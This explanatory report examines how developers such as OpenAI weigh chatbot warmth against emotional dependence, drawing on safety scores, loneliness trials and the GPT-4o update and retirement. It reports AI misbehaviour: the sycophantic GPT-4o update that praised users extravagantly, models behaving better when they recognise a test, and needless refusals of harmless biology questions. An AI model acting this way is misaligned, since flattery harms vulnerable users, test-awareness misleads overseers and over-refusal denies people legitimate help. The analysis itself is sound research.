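The score also depends on which replies OpenAI counts as encouraging dependence and which it counts as acceptably warm. If OpenAI relaxed its policy, the same replies could score higher. Its rules are stricter for teenagers than for adults, so a reply that passes the test for adults may fail the one for teenagers. Both sets of rules may be sensible, but someone who thinks OpenAI's policy is too permissive or too strict has little reason to be impressed by a high score.

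Automated graders also make mistakes. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and elsewhere, used a language model to judge how chatbots treated simulated users. Most of the human experts agreed with the model's judgment in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed. If OpenAI's grader were that unreliable, its errors could easily exceed the gap between 96.1% and 98.9%. It may do better, because it applies a single company's written policy. Some of its errors would also affect both models equally and cancel out.

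Models may also recognise a test and behave better than usual. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI found more signs of such awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. A lonely test character who begs a chatbot not to leave in unusually polished language is probably among the easier ones to recognise. If so, newer models' scores could improve faster than their behaviour with real users.

Each company can write its own policy and choose its own test conversations, so pass rates are hard to compare between companies. Common tests run by outside organisations make comparison easier. In August 2026 Transluce, an organisation that studies the behaviour of AI systems, published results for 77 versions of models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. It simulated more than 50,000 conversations with people experiencing suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. To make the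 simulations more realistic, it used anonymised information from OpenAI and Anthropic about how real users seek mental health support. Newer models responded much better to an obvious crisis, but some still struggled with less clear-cut cases such as role-play about suicide.

Transluce also studied how the apps most people use differ from the models that outside testers usually reach through a programming interface. The difference matters for dependence too, because an app may remind users to take a break or, like the warm chatbot, bring up something they mentioned last week. But Transluce's evaluation concerns acute crises, and a person who is slowly giving up their friends for a chatbot may never write a message that looks like an emergency.

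### How many users are emotionally attached?

Unlike pass rates, usage data can give an idea of how common attachment is. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users, or 1.2 million people, showed heightened attachment. By September 2026, more than a billion people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). The same rate would now give at least 1.5 million people, but the models have changed since the estimate, so the rate may have changed too.

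The figure depends heavily on the cut-off. Attachment ranges from thanking a chatbot affectionately to being unable to get through a day without it, so someone has to decide where "heightened" begins, and could honestly choose different points. For example, a developer might score each user's attachment from 0 to 100 and find that the share of users above a given score halves with every five points. If a cut-off of 80 gave 0.15%, a cut-off of 70 would give 0.6%, or 4.8 million people out of 800 million, and a cut-off of 90 would give about 0.04%, or 300,000.

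Small classification errors matter a great deal when the thing being counted is rare. If the method wrongly flagged one in every thousand users who were not attached, it would produce about 800,000 false alarms, two-thirds of the 1.2 million. The method would also miss people who are dependent but don't write about it. For example, someone might spend every evening asking a chatbot about recipes and football because they are lonely, and the text wouldn't show that they have stopped answering the phone.

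A weekly figure also doesn't show how long attachment lasts. If the same 1.2 million people were attached all year, a fairly small group would have a serious and lasting problem. If each person's attachment lasted four weeks and never returned, 13 successive groups, or 15.6 million people in total, would be attached over the year. A developer might offer the first group help with cutting down, but leave the second alone if most of them recovered without difficulty. To tell the groups apart, it would have to follow the same users over time.

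OpenAI's 0.15% is a share of everyone who used ChatGPT in a week, including people who only wanted help with a spreadsheet. If 5% of users came for company, and all the attached users were among them, the rate in that group would be 3%. A developer deciding whether to make a companionship feature warmer should care more about that rate than about the 0.15%.

Anthropic has published a figure with a different denominator, classing 2.9% of conversations with its Claude models as emotional. This does not show that Claude's users are more attached, although it is about 20 times OpenAI's figure. Asking for advice about a break-up counts as emotional use but need not involve attachment to the chatbot. The share of conversations also does not show how many people are involved. For example, it would be 2.9% if every user had one emotional conversation in 34.

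For a release decision, the share of users who are attached matters less than whether a new version changes it. A developer could learn something about that change from an A/B test even if its cut-off for attachment were somewhat arbitrary, as long as it kept the cut-off and method the same. If a warmer model raised the share from 0.15% to 0.18%, that would add 240,000 people at ChatGPT's size in October 2025. To have an 80% chance of detecting that rise at the usual significance level, the developer would need roughly 290,000 users in each group. A company with hundreds of millions of users could run such a test, but the test would have to last long enough for attachment to develop.

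Even a reliable increase in emotional dependence would be evidence only about the harms of release. The warmer model might also have comforted many people who never became attached to it.

### The chart of safety against helpfulness

OpenAI's cards do have a way to show safety and helpfulness together. A chart in the Astra card plots how often a model handles harmful requests safely against how helpful it is with legitimate ones. Astra does better on both than GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls this a Pareto improvement, a term from economics for a change that improves at least one thing and makes nothing worse.

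When a model gives fewer needless refusals and fewer unsafe answers, OpenAI doesn't have to decide how many needless refusals it would accept to prevent one unsafe answer. Better training can sometimes reduce both. For example, a model that understands questions about medication more accurately can help a worried parent and still recognise someone planning an overdose.

But the chart combines many kinds of request, and a model can improve overall while becoming less helpful in one area. In the same card's biology tests, for example, Astra responded safely to 99.8% of the most severe requests, up from 94.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it also needlessly refused 2.2% of harmless biology questions, up from 1.1%.

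Whether that was worthwhile depends partly on how often people make each kind of request. For example, if the test rates held in real use and people asked 1,000 harmless questions for every severe one, Astra would refuse about 200 more harmless questions for each unsafe answer it avoided. Most people would accept those extra refusals to keep Astra from helping with a biological weapon, since a student can look up a refused question elsewhere. They might not accept them to prevent a milder harm. The chart would look the same in both cases because it shows only how much each measure changed, so readers have to judge what the changes are worth.

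The chart is also limited in what it shows about companionship, because it measures helpfulness by whether a model answers legitimate requests without needless refusals, excessive caveats or a judgmental tone. A model that answered the widower politely but coolly would have refused nothing, so the chart would probably not register his loss, even though he might badly miss the old version's warmth. If the model urged him to see a counsellor every time he mentioned his wife, the repeated advice might count as an excessive caveat, so the chart could capture some of the harm of being too cautious.

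A developer could make a more useful chart for this decision by plotting how often a model's replies encourage dependence against how much comfort they give, as judged by users some weeks later. If one model were warmer and another safer, the developer would still have to choose between them, but could see how much comfort would be lost by choosing the safer one.

### Which benefits the cards measure

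OpenAI measures some benefits in detail, especially good answers to health questions. HealthBench, its public test of health performance and safety, awards points when a reply contains what it should. A separate version, HealthBench Professional, covers tasks for clinicians. Astra scored 64.7 out of 100 on the professional version, compared with 60.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On the original, Astra scored 58.3 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.0.

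Measures of benefit such as HealthBench also need careful design. Longer answers tend to earn more points because they have more chances to include something on the grading list, even if the extra text makes them less useful. OpenAI therefore subtracts points for length, and on the professional version it deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, so its raw score of 68.2 fell by about 3.5 points.

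The adjustment raises the scores of short answers, but may not fully offset the effect of their length. GPT-6 Sol's replies on HealthBench were about 45% shorter than GPT-5.6 Sol's, and its adjusted score was 53.2, down from 57.0 for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says this is because the shorter answers covered fewer of the details that the test grades. A frightened person might still have preferred them, but a test of replies can't show that, or whether anyone saw a doctor sooner or recovered faster.

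The Astra card has no comparable test of companionship. It reports scores for mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance, but all three reward a model for avoiding bad replies. The card therefore scores the chatbot's possible harm to a lonely person but not its possible comfort. This favours caution in meetings where people base their arguments on the card. Product teams have other figures, such as approval ratings and how often users return, which favour warmth. Neither set of figures measures how much better or worse users' lives have become.

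OpenAI has begun to fill part of the gap with MentalHealthBench, released in September 2026, which tests whether replies are helpful as well as safe. More than 80 licensed mental health experts helped develop it. OpenAI observed that most earlier tests focused on emergencies, whereas people also talk to chatbots about everyday stress and difficult relationships. By October, OpenAI had included the test in a system card, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026). A model that avoided unsafe replies by sending everyone to a helpline should score badly on MentalHealthBench, so it complements the one-sided test of emotional reliance.

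ImpactBench uses one method to measure many kinds of good and bad behaviour. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues tested ten models in 48,540 simulated conversations, using 809 measures drawn from 26 existing benchmarks. The models showed the desirable behaviour in 68.7% of the relevant evaluations, but avoided the undesirable behaviour in only 53.1%. They commonly did well at emotional support and did worst at supporting people's own learning, a weakness relevant to the tutoring chatbot that does a student's work.

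On ImpactBench, the best and worst models differed by 15.9 percentage points in showing desirable behaviour and by 38.6 points in avoiding undesirable behaviour. This suggests that a developer choosing among models has more to gain from comparing their harms than their benefits, at least on these measures. But the ranking of the models changed with how the researchers weighted the measures. Suppose one model scores 75% for desirable behaviour and 50% for avoiding harm, and another scores 65% for both. With equal weights, the second model scores higher overall, 65% to 62.5%. If desirable behaviour counts three times as much, the first scores higher, about 69% to 65%.

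## Do chatbots relieve loneliness or make it worse?

Most people feel less lonely right after talking to a friendly chatbot, but researchers have not shown that this relief lasts. In the largest trial so far, people who used a warm chatbot for a month ended up about as lonely as people who used a cold one. Heavy users are lonelier than light users, and surveys that follow people for a year suggest that chatbots may be part of the reason. But lonely people also seek out chatbots, which makes any harm hard to measure.

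### Relief after a conversation

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) reports a series of experiments on short-term relief, which Harvard Business School partly funded. In one of them, people recruited online spent 15 minutes chatting with an AI companion, chatting with another person, watching YouTube or doing nothing, and rated their loneliness on a 100-point scale before and afterwards. Loneliness fell by 6.8 points among the 54 people who talked to the companion and by 7.1 among the 46 who talked to a person. It rose by 4.9 points among those who did nothing and fell by 3.1 among those who watched YouTube, though the YouTube drop was not statistically significant.

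De Freitas and colleagues concluded that an AI companion relieves loneliness about as well as another person does. However, their experiment compared the companion with a stranger, a randomly matched fellow participant, rather than with a friend. The groups of about 50 were also too small to reveal a modest difference between the companion and the stranger.

A larger experiment, with 1,381 people, comes closer to the choice a developer faces because it compared warm and cold versions of the same model. The researchers instructed GPT-4 to act as a caring companion, as a formal assistant, or as a tool that could help only with arithmetic, unit conversion and grammar. After 15 minutes, loneliness fell by 8.7 points with the companion and 2.1 with the assistant, a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations. It barely changed with the limited tool. Participants also felt much more heard by the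 companion, rating it 71 out of 100, compared with 25 for the assistant.

Some of this relief may come from participants guessing what the researchers hoped to find, which is probably easy when they answer the same questions about loneliness before and after chatting with a kind companion. In a further experiment with 713 people, the researchers asked about loneliness only after the chat. The companion's users were still 11 points less lonely than users of the limited tool, so the repeated questions can't explain the whole effect.

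De Freitas and colleagues also ran a week-long experiment. Their reported results cover 314 people who chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes a day and a control group of 362 who only answered daily questions about their loneliness. The companion's users were on average 5.9 points less lonely after a chat than before it, about a fifth of a standard deviation. The drop was largest on the first day and then held steady. More people quit the chatbot group than the control group (23% against 14%), but the results were similar when the researchers included the people who quit.

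However, the relief seems to have worn off between chats. Over the week, the companion's users had an average loneliness score of 36.6 before chatting. The control group scored 37.1 on the second day, 35.0 on the third and 33.1 on the fifth. So the companion's users seem to have started each day about as lonely as people without one. Loneliness fell over the week in both groups, and at least as fast in the control group. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that participants may have found the daily check-ins themselves supportive.

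Relief that lasts only an evening is still a benefit. If the widower from the earlier examples enjoys two hours he would otherwise have spent miserable, the developer can reasonably count those hours in the chatbot's favour, but it can't assume he has become less lonely in general. A questionnaire given minutes after a chat also can't measure harm that comes later. If he stops answering his friends' messages because he would rather talk to the chatbot, he may feel better that evening and not notice the loss until his friends stop writing.

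### Trials lasting several weeks

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) measured the immediate and longer-term effects of talking to a chatbot. The researchers, from the University of Oxford, the UK government's AI Security Institute and two other organisations, made five versions of one model, ranging from very formal to very warm. They did this by strengthening or weakening a pattern in the model's internal activity. The warm versions joked, expressed emotions, claimed to have had experiences of their own and showed interest in getting to know the user. The researchers randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to one version and to either personal and emotional topics or British politics. Participants talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

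Right after a chat, people who used a warm version were in a slightly better mood than those who used a cold one, by 2.5 points on a 100-point scale. By the end of the month, the researchers detected no difference in emotional health (depression, anxiety and general wellbeing) or in social health (loneliness and social connection). The estimated effects were 0.00 and 0.04 standard deviations, and the margins of error ruled out effects much larger than 0.1 in either direction. Even a trial of this size could miss a much smaller effect, but it gives good reason to doubt that the better mood after each chat makes people less lonely over a month.

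The trial also shows how an A/B test lasting only a few days could mislead a developer, because it would measure the warm version when it is most appealing. In the first session, participants found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth session, the lead had shrunk to 4 points because people had tired of the warm versions and grown to like the cold ones more.

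People became more attached to the warm versions than to the cold ones. On a 100-point scale, they were about 6 points sadder when conversations ended and about 6 points more interested in seeking AI companionship in future. The researchers were especially concerned about participants who liked the chatbot less as time went on but felt sadder when conversations ended, which they called a sign of dependency forming. This pattern fitted 23% of participants. About one more person fitted it for every 23 who used a warm version instead of a cold one, or for every 11 when they also discussed emotional topics.

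The standard behind these figures is evidently much looser than the one behind OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of its users are unusually attached, so they don't mean that one in 23 users of a warm chatbot will become seriously dependent. Most of the rise in sadness also came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access. The researchers compared warm versions with cold ones, so a developer that makes a friendly chatbot slightly friendlier should probably expect a smaller effect. It should still expect some effect, because attachment peaked at a moderate level of warmth, a little above that of a typical model released in 2025, and a small increase could bring such a model closer to the peak.

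After a month, discussing personal and emotional topics had left people with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than discussing politics. To see whether the emotional conversations had done harm, Kirk and colleagues compared both groups with another 1,506 people who had talked to the chatbot only once. The emotional group was doing about as well as the single-session group, and the politics group slightly better. This suggests that the emotional conversations did little good or harm, but the researchers had not randomly assigned people to the month-long study or the single session. The emotional group also had to discuss emotional topics every weekday, whether or not they wanted to, so someone who turns to a chatbot only on bad evenings might benefit more.

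OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ran the month-long trial of 981 ChatGPT users mentioned earlier. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. Four of the paper's 11 authors worked at OpenAI. The researchers assigned participants to use text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to have different kinds of conversation. These assignments made little difference to loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. Since every participant used ChatGPT, the trial can't show whether they would have been better off without it.

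A smaller trial, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), did include people who used no companion. It found that the chatbot had no significant overall effect on participants' loneliness, relationships or social health. But with only 183 participants, it could easily have missed an effect smaller than about 0.4 standard deviations, and any lasting effect consistent with Kirk and colleagues' results would be smaller than that.

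### Why heavy users are lonelier

In OpenAI and MIT's randomised trial, people who chose to use ChatGPT more fared worse. This doesn't show that heavier use harmed them, because the researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot and conversation but let participants decide how long to spend chatting. If lonelier people chose to spend longer, heavy users would be lonelier even if ChatGPT had no effect on them.

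Suppose 1,000 people use a chatbot. Of these, 200 are lonely and score 60 on a 100-point loneliness scale, and the other 800 score 30. Half of the lonely people become heavy users, compared with one in eight of the others.

| | Lonely people | Other people | Average loneliness if heavy use has no effect | Average loneliness if heavy use lowers it by 5 points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heavy users | 100 | 100 | 45 | 40 |
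| Light users | 100 | 700 | about 34 | about 34 |

If the chatbot has no effect on loneliness, heavy users are still about 11 points lonelier than light users. If heavy use makes each person 5 points less lonely, heavy users are still about 6 points lonelier. A developer that looked only at the averages would wrongly conclude in the second case that the chatbot was harming heavy users. It could also miss a real harm from a product that appealed mostly to sociable people, because their good health might hide it.

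Random assignment would solve the problem. If the developer could choose 500 of the 1,000 people at random to be heavy users, each half would contain about 100 lonely people and would average 36 before the experiment. If heavy use then lowered loneliness by 5 points, heavy users would average 31 and light users 36.

Without random assignment, researchers can compare people who were equally lonely at the start. In the example, lonely heavy users would score 55 and lonely light users 60, which reveals the benefit. But researchers can match people only on things they have measured. If the lonely people who used the chatbot heavily had just lost a job or a partner, they might have become lonelier anyway.

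Self-selection also affects one of the trial's findings about voice. OpenAI and MIT Media Lab's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT* reports that voice modes were associated with better wellbeing when people used them briefly, but with worse outcomes when people used them for long periods every day. Because participants chose how long to use the mode they were assigned, a time limit on voice chats might help people less than the finding suggests.

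Alongside the trial, OpenAI used software to analyse nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions and surveyed some of the users. The vast majority of conversations contained no signs of emotional engagement. Even among the heaviest users of voice mode, only a small group often had emotional conversations with ChatGPT, and these users were more likely to say they considered it a friend. These findings help developers know where to look for dependence, but they don't show whether ChatGPT made these users' lives better or worse. The users may have wanted a friend because they already had few.

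*Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines users of Character.AI, an app on which people talk to invented characters. The earlier version, *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), describes a survey of 1,131 users, 244 of whom also donated chats totalling 413,509 messages. People who used the app mainly for companionship had lower wellbeing. The link was stronger among those who used it intensively, confided in it more or had little support from other people.

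The finding about confiding stands out because people who tell others about themselves usually have higher wellbeing. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* offers one explanation, that a chatbot can't share personal information in return as a friend would. Another possible explanation is that people in serious trouble have more to confide, and some have nobody else to tell. A survey taken at one time can't distinguish between these explanations. It also can't explain why intensive users who were proud of their use, or found it meaningful, reported good wellbeing. The app may have helped them, or people who are doing well may take a more positive view of their habits.

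### Following people for a year

Researchers can see whether loneliness or chatbot use rises first if they survey the same people repeatedly. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) followed more than 2,000 adults from Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia for a year, asking every four months how often they had used chatbots for social purposes, such as regular conversation or advice on life decisions. In each survey, between 26% and 30% had done so, according to *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026).

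Folk and Dunn found links in both directions between chatbot use and emotional isolation. People who felt more isolated in one survey tended to use chatbots more four months later, and people who increased their use tended to feel more isolated in the next survey. If both links are causal, a lonely person could get caught in a cycle of relying more on chatbots and feeling more isolated as a result.

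The evidence that chatbots worsen loneliness is weaker than the evidence that lonely people turn to chatbots, and it comes from a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but heavier use was not followed by a significant drop in connection. Folk and Dunn describe their analysis as exploratory and urge caution. Fewer than half of the participants completed all four surveys.

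Even when chatbot use rises before loneliness does, both may have the same cause. Suppose a man's closest friend begins to drift away in the spring, so he talks to a chatbot more over the summer. By autumn the friendship is over and he feels very isolated. Folk and Dunn asked about major events such as breakups and moving house, which reduces this problem, but a fading friendship would probably not count as one.

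*Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports on a survey that Character.AI users took twice, about a year apart. Sustained companionship with the chatbots predicted lower wellbeing, and the data suggest that this was because people spent less time with other people. If so, developers should worry more about that lost time than about the content of the conversations. But only 439 of the original 1,182 participants returned for the second round. The results would look too negative if people who felt better had deleted the app and ignored the survey, or too positive if those who felt worst had stopped responding. The researchers applied a statistical correction for dropout, but that correction depends on assumptions about why people left.

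*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) compares changes in the language of companion users with changes in the language of similar people who did not use companions. The users expressed more loneliness and more suicidal thoughts, although they also wrote more about other people. They used more language related to grief too, which could confound the comparison. A bereavement might have led some of them to try a companion and also caused much of their loneliness.

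None of these studies used random assignment, and they could all be biased in the same way, because people whose lives are getting worse have more reason to seek out a chatbot. Still, their results are hard to reconcile with a large, lasting benefit. If companions made most lonely users much less lonely, heavy users followed for a year should at least sometimes do better than expected, but on average these studies did not find that.

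### What would the user be doing otherwise?

Whether a chatbot helps also depends on what it replaces. In *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, Li, Folk and colleagues (2026) followed 296 first-semester university students for two weeks. Some texted every day with Sam, a chatbot designed on principles from research on good relationships. Others texted with a randomly chosen first-year student, or wrote a short journal entry. Texting with another student relieved loneliness more than texting with Sam did.

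In the 15-minute experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, a stranger was no better than a chatbot at easing loneliness. The two-week study may have found otherwise because students who text for a fortnight can get to know each other, meet for coffee and support each other. UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* quotes a researcher who suggests that giving support as well as receiving it makes people feel that they matter. It also says that the chatbot, Sam, appeared to ease negative moods, and that the study did not show chatbots to be harmful.

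In the trial in which people gave up AI assistants, Zhao and colleagues compared ordinary AI use with almost none. Few participants were looking for company, and 84.4% used AI mostly for productivity. Those who stopped for two weeks became slightly less lonely. They also met more people in person and spent more time socialising than those who stopped for one day. Some said they had asked other people for help with tasks they would normally have given to AI.

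A chatbot might therefore make people lonelier simply by being useful. Someone who asks ChatGPT how to fix a bicycle has one less reason to ask a neighbour. If the harm arises this way, a developer could make its chatbot colder without reducing the harm. A warning about emotional reliance wouldn't help much either, since someone asking about bicycle repairs isn't relying on the chatbot for emotional support.

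The reduction in loneliness was only just statistically significant, though. If giving up AI had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference that large about 3% of the time. Participants also knew they had given up AI, so they may have made a special effort to see people. But the difference in loneliness persisted two weeks after they started using AI again, perhaps because some of them had rebuilt habits that lasted.

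The randomised experiments give different answers partly because they compare chatbots with different things:

| Comparison | Study | Length | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doing nothing | De Freitas and colleagues | 15 minutes | Less lonely after the chatbot |
| Colder chatbot | De Freitas and colleagues | 15 minutes | Less lonely after the warm chatbot |
| Colder chatbot | Kirk and colleagues | Four weeks | No detectable difference in social health; more attachment to the warm chatbot |
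| Human stranger | De Freitas and colleagues | 15 minutes | Similar relief |
| Fellow student | Li, Folk and colleagues | Two weeks | Less lonely after texting with the student |
| Almost no AI | Zhao and colleagues | Two weeks | Slightly less lonely without AI |

A developer deciding whether to make an existing chatbot warmer should mainly compare the warm version with the current one, since its users will have a chatbot either way. Kirk and colleagues' trial is the best evidence for that decision. It supports the claim that a warm chatbot makes people feel better in the moment, but not that it leaves them less lonely. If the developer is building a new app for people who don't use chatbots, the right comparison is with whatever those people do now.

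Human company is the right comparison only if it is available. A student surrounded by other new students could probably text one of them instead. The widower might otherwise spend the evening with his friends or alone in front of the television. Giving up an evening with friends is a loss even if he enjoys the chatbot, but giving up an evening of television may not be. A developer could ask a sample of users, on random evenings, what they would be doing if the chatbot were unavailable. Their guesses would be imperfect but more informative than the number of hours they spend chatting.

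### Who gains and who loses?

Isolated older people may have the most to gain, because a chatbot is less likely to replace time with friends if they already see few people. Elizabeth Dunn, the senior researcher on the student trial, has suggested that companion chatbots could be valuable for them. In a New York pilot programme, nearly 1,000 older adults talked to an AI chatbot and reported a decline in loneliness, according to Fortune (2026). But people often join such programmes when they feel especially bad, and many would have felt better a few months later anyway. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how much of such a decline the chatbot caused.

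*A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes a study of 291 older adults who lived alone. Those who often used a smart speaker were less lonely two months later. Self-selection could exaggerate the benefit, because healthier, more active people may find it easier to learn to use a new device.

Older people could plausibly benefit most from chatbots, but the evidence is weakest for them because the randomised trials are too small to settle the question. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* combines three trials with 190 participants in total. On average, loneliness fell by a fairly large 0.67 standard deviations, but the margin of error ran from a reduction of 2.57 to an increase of 1.23, so the true effect could be an enormous benefit or a serious harm.

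Among adults in general, researchers disagree about whether the loneliest users do better or worse than others. The Character.AI survey found the poorest wellbeing among intensive users with few people to support them. But *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* cites a large Japanese study in which companion users had higher wellbeing than non-users, especially if they were very lonely. The studies involved different products and cultures, and they made different comparisons, since the Character.AI researchers surveyed only the app's users. A lonely person could be better off with a companion than without one and still do worse than other users.

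A chatbot's effects may also depend on how human it seems to the user. In the 183-person trial, participants with a stronger desire for social connection tended to see the chatbot as more human, and those who saw it that way reported larger effects on their relationships with family and friends. In the OpenAI and MIT trial, people who tended to become strongly attached in relationships, or who viewed ChatGPT as a friend, were more likely to have bad outcomes. These are correlations, but they suggest that the users most attracted to a warm personality may also be most at risk.

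Benefits may also be concentrated in a few people. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review of research on companions, cites a study in which 3% of Replika users said the app had helped prevent them from killing themselves. Those users can't know what they would have done without it. But if even a small fraction of them were right, a developer that withdrew a companion because it did nothing for the average user could cause deaths.

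Kirk and colleagues found an average effect of about zero, which could mean that hardly anyone was affected or that some users gained about as much as others lost. A developer might decide differently in each case. In the second, if the developer could tell in advance who would gain, it could offer those users the warm version and give everyone else a more neutral one.

Most of the randomised experiments can't identify those people, because they recruited ordinary adults or students and assigned them a chatbot. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, only 4% of participants had been using AI daily for company or emotional support. The average result may be quite different for people who want an AI companion. A developer could study them by inviting lonely adults to sign up for a warmer mode, then giving it to a random half immediately and to the rest six months later. Everyone in both groups would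 have wanted the warmer mode, so self-selection could not explain a difference between them at six months.

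## How did developers decide the contested cases?

Developers have rarely had evidence of that quality for contested release decisions. OpenAI launched a flattering version of GPT-4o after a small A/B test, and about three months later withdrew GPT-4o without considering how attached some users were to it. It then announced an erotic "adult mode" for ChatGPT, which its own wellbeing advisers opposed, and eventually shelved the plan. In China, ByteDance and Alibaba closed their companion features on the day a regulation against emotional dependence took effect.

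### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI meant the April 2025 update to make GPT-4o more useful. Its engineers built many candidates that were supposed to be better at science, coding and intuition, and kept the few with the best scores for intelligence and safety. Users in an A/B test preferred one of these, which staff called HH, and returned to it most often, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

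HH had become sycophantic during training. OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers and adjusting the models to produce more like the high-scoring ones. For this update, it combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main score's influence, which had limited sycophancy. The A/B test relied on similar ratings, so it was unlikely to reveal the problem.

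The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly, and it set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem. But OpenAI had not asked its expert testers to look for sycophancy, and some of them worried more about the model's style. OpenAI's release process had no sycophancy test, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022, and it did not yet include OpenAI's research on emotional reliance. The people making the decision therefore had favourable numbers and only a feeling that the model was slightly off to weigh against them.

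Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw the update, but neither OpenAI nor the reporters name the person who made the final decision. OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday, April 25. Users soon complained of absurd flattery. When one jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday the company had decided to reverse the update. It changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the flattery and spent about a day restoring the previous version.

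The previous version, known internally as GG, was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said publicly that the last couple of updates had made the chatbot too flattering. But GG was better at mathematics, science and coding than the versions before it. To keep those gains, OpenAI accepted a milder form of sycophancy that weekend, a second trade-off that attracted far less attention.

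Keeping GG may have mattered more than launching HH, because HH was in general use for only a few days and ChatGPT kept flattering some users through the spring and summer. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. These cases can't show how often such crises happened, or how many would have happened with a less flattering model. OpenAI didn't know, because at the time it searched conversations for fraud and foreign influence operations but not for signs of distress.

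OpenAI later promised to block launches over qualitative concerns even when A/B results look good. But it still counted return visits as a sign of usefulness, although HH had brought more people back and OpenAI had decided within days that HH was bad for users. When OpenAI set a goal in October 2025 of 5% more daily users, Turley warned that the company faced the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen. OpenAI could have met that goal by making ChatGPT better at spreadsheets or by making it more flattering, and the number of daily users would not have shown which it had done.

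### The removal and retirement of GPT-4o

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which flattered users less and challenged delusional thinking more. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, noted that OpenAI gave no notice period and that the older models disappeared from an account once it received GPT-5.

Many users were furious at losing GPT-4o. Some had used it for work, and others wrote as if they had lost a friend. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes in which a user said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety, depression and some of the darkest periods of their life. Within days OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers. Altman told reporters that the company had "screwed some things up", according to Platformer's *My dinner with Altman*. It had assumed almost everyone would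 be happy with an upgrade, and had not considered the relationships some people had formed with GPT-4o. He added that these people were a very small percentage of users.

In April the company gave too much weight to what users liked, and in August too little. It based neither decision on an estimate of how much the model's warmth helped people, or which people it helped.

Altman promised plenty of notice if OpenAI ever retired GPT-4o again. On January 29, 2026, the company announced that it would retire the model on February 13, giving users 15 days' notice. Platformer had argued after the first removal that people deserve at least several months, except where a model poses a risk of catastrophic harm. Anthropic had given about two months' notice when it retired three of its Claude 3 models in 2025.

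OpenAI (2026) said it was retiring GPT-4o because newer models offered adjustable warmth and better support for creative work, and because only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. The announcement did not mention harm. But officials said in internal meetings that they had found it difficult to contain the model's potential for harmful outcomes, according to *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model That People Loved*, a *Wall Street Journal* report reprinted by To Vima. A company facing lawsuits over a model has an obvious reason not to call it dangerous in public, but leaving harm out of the announcement also kept users from arguing with one of OpenAI's actual reasons.

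The 0.1% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. By then only people who paid at least $20 a month could use GPT-4o, and they had to select it from a submenu for every new chat. The figure therefore leaves out people who would have liked the model but didn't pay for it or look for it each time. It also doesn't measure how much the model meant to those who remained. The number of remaining users is uncertain too. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts it at about 100,000, while To Vima suggests it could be hundreds of thousands.

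Some of those users believed the model had saved their lives. Brandon Estrella, a 42-year-old marketer in Arizona, said it talked him out of a suicide attempt in April 2025. He also credited it with helping him manage chronic pain and repair his relationship with his parents. Anina Lampret, a former family therapist in England, said her AI persona had made her more confident, and feared that losing the model could drive some users to suicide. More than 20,000 people signed petitions in its defence. Some users compared the accusations against GPT-4o to the old panic about violence in video games.

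The case against the model also rested on reports of harm to individual users. A California judge had just consolidated 13 lawsuits involving ChatGPT users who killed themselves, attempted suicide, suffered mental breakdowns or, in at least one case, killed someone else. The Human Line Project, a support group for victims, had collected about 300 cases of delusions linked to chatbots and said most involved GPT-4o. A lawyer for some of the plaintiffs argued that OpenAI should have acted sooner.

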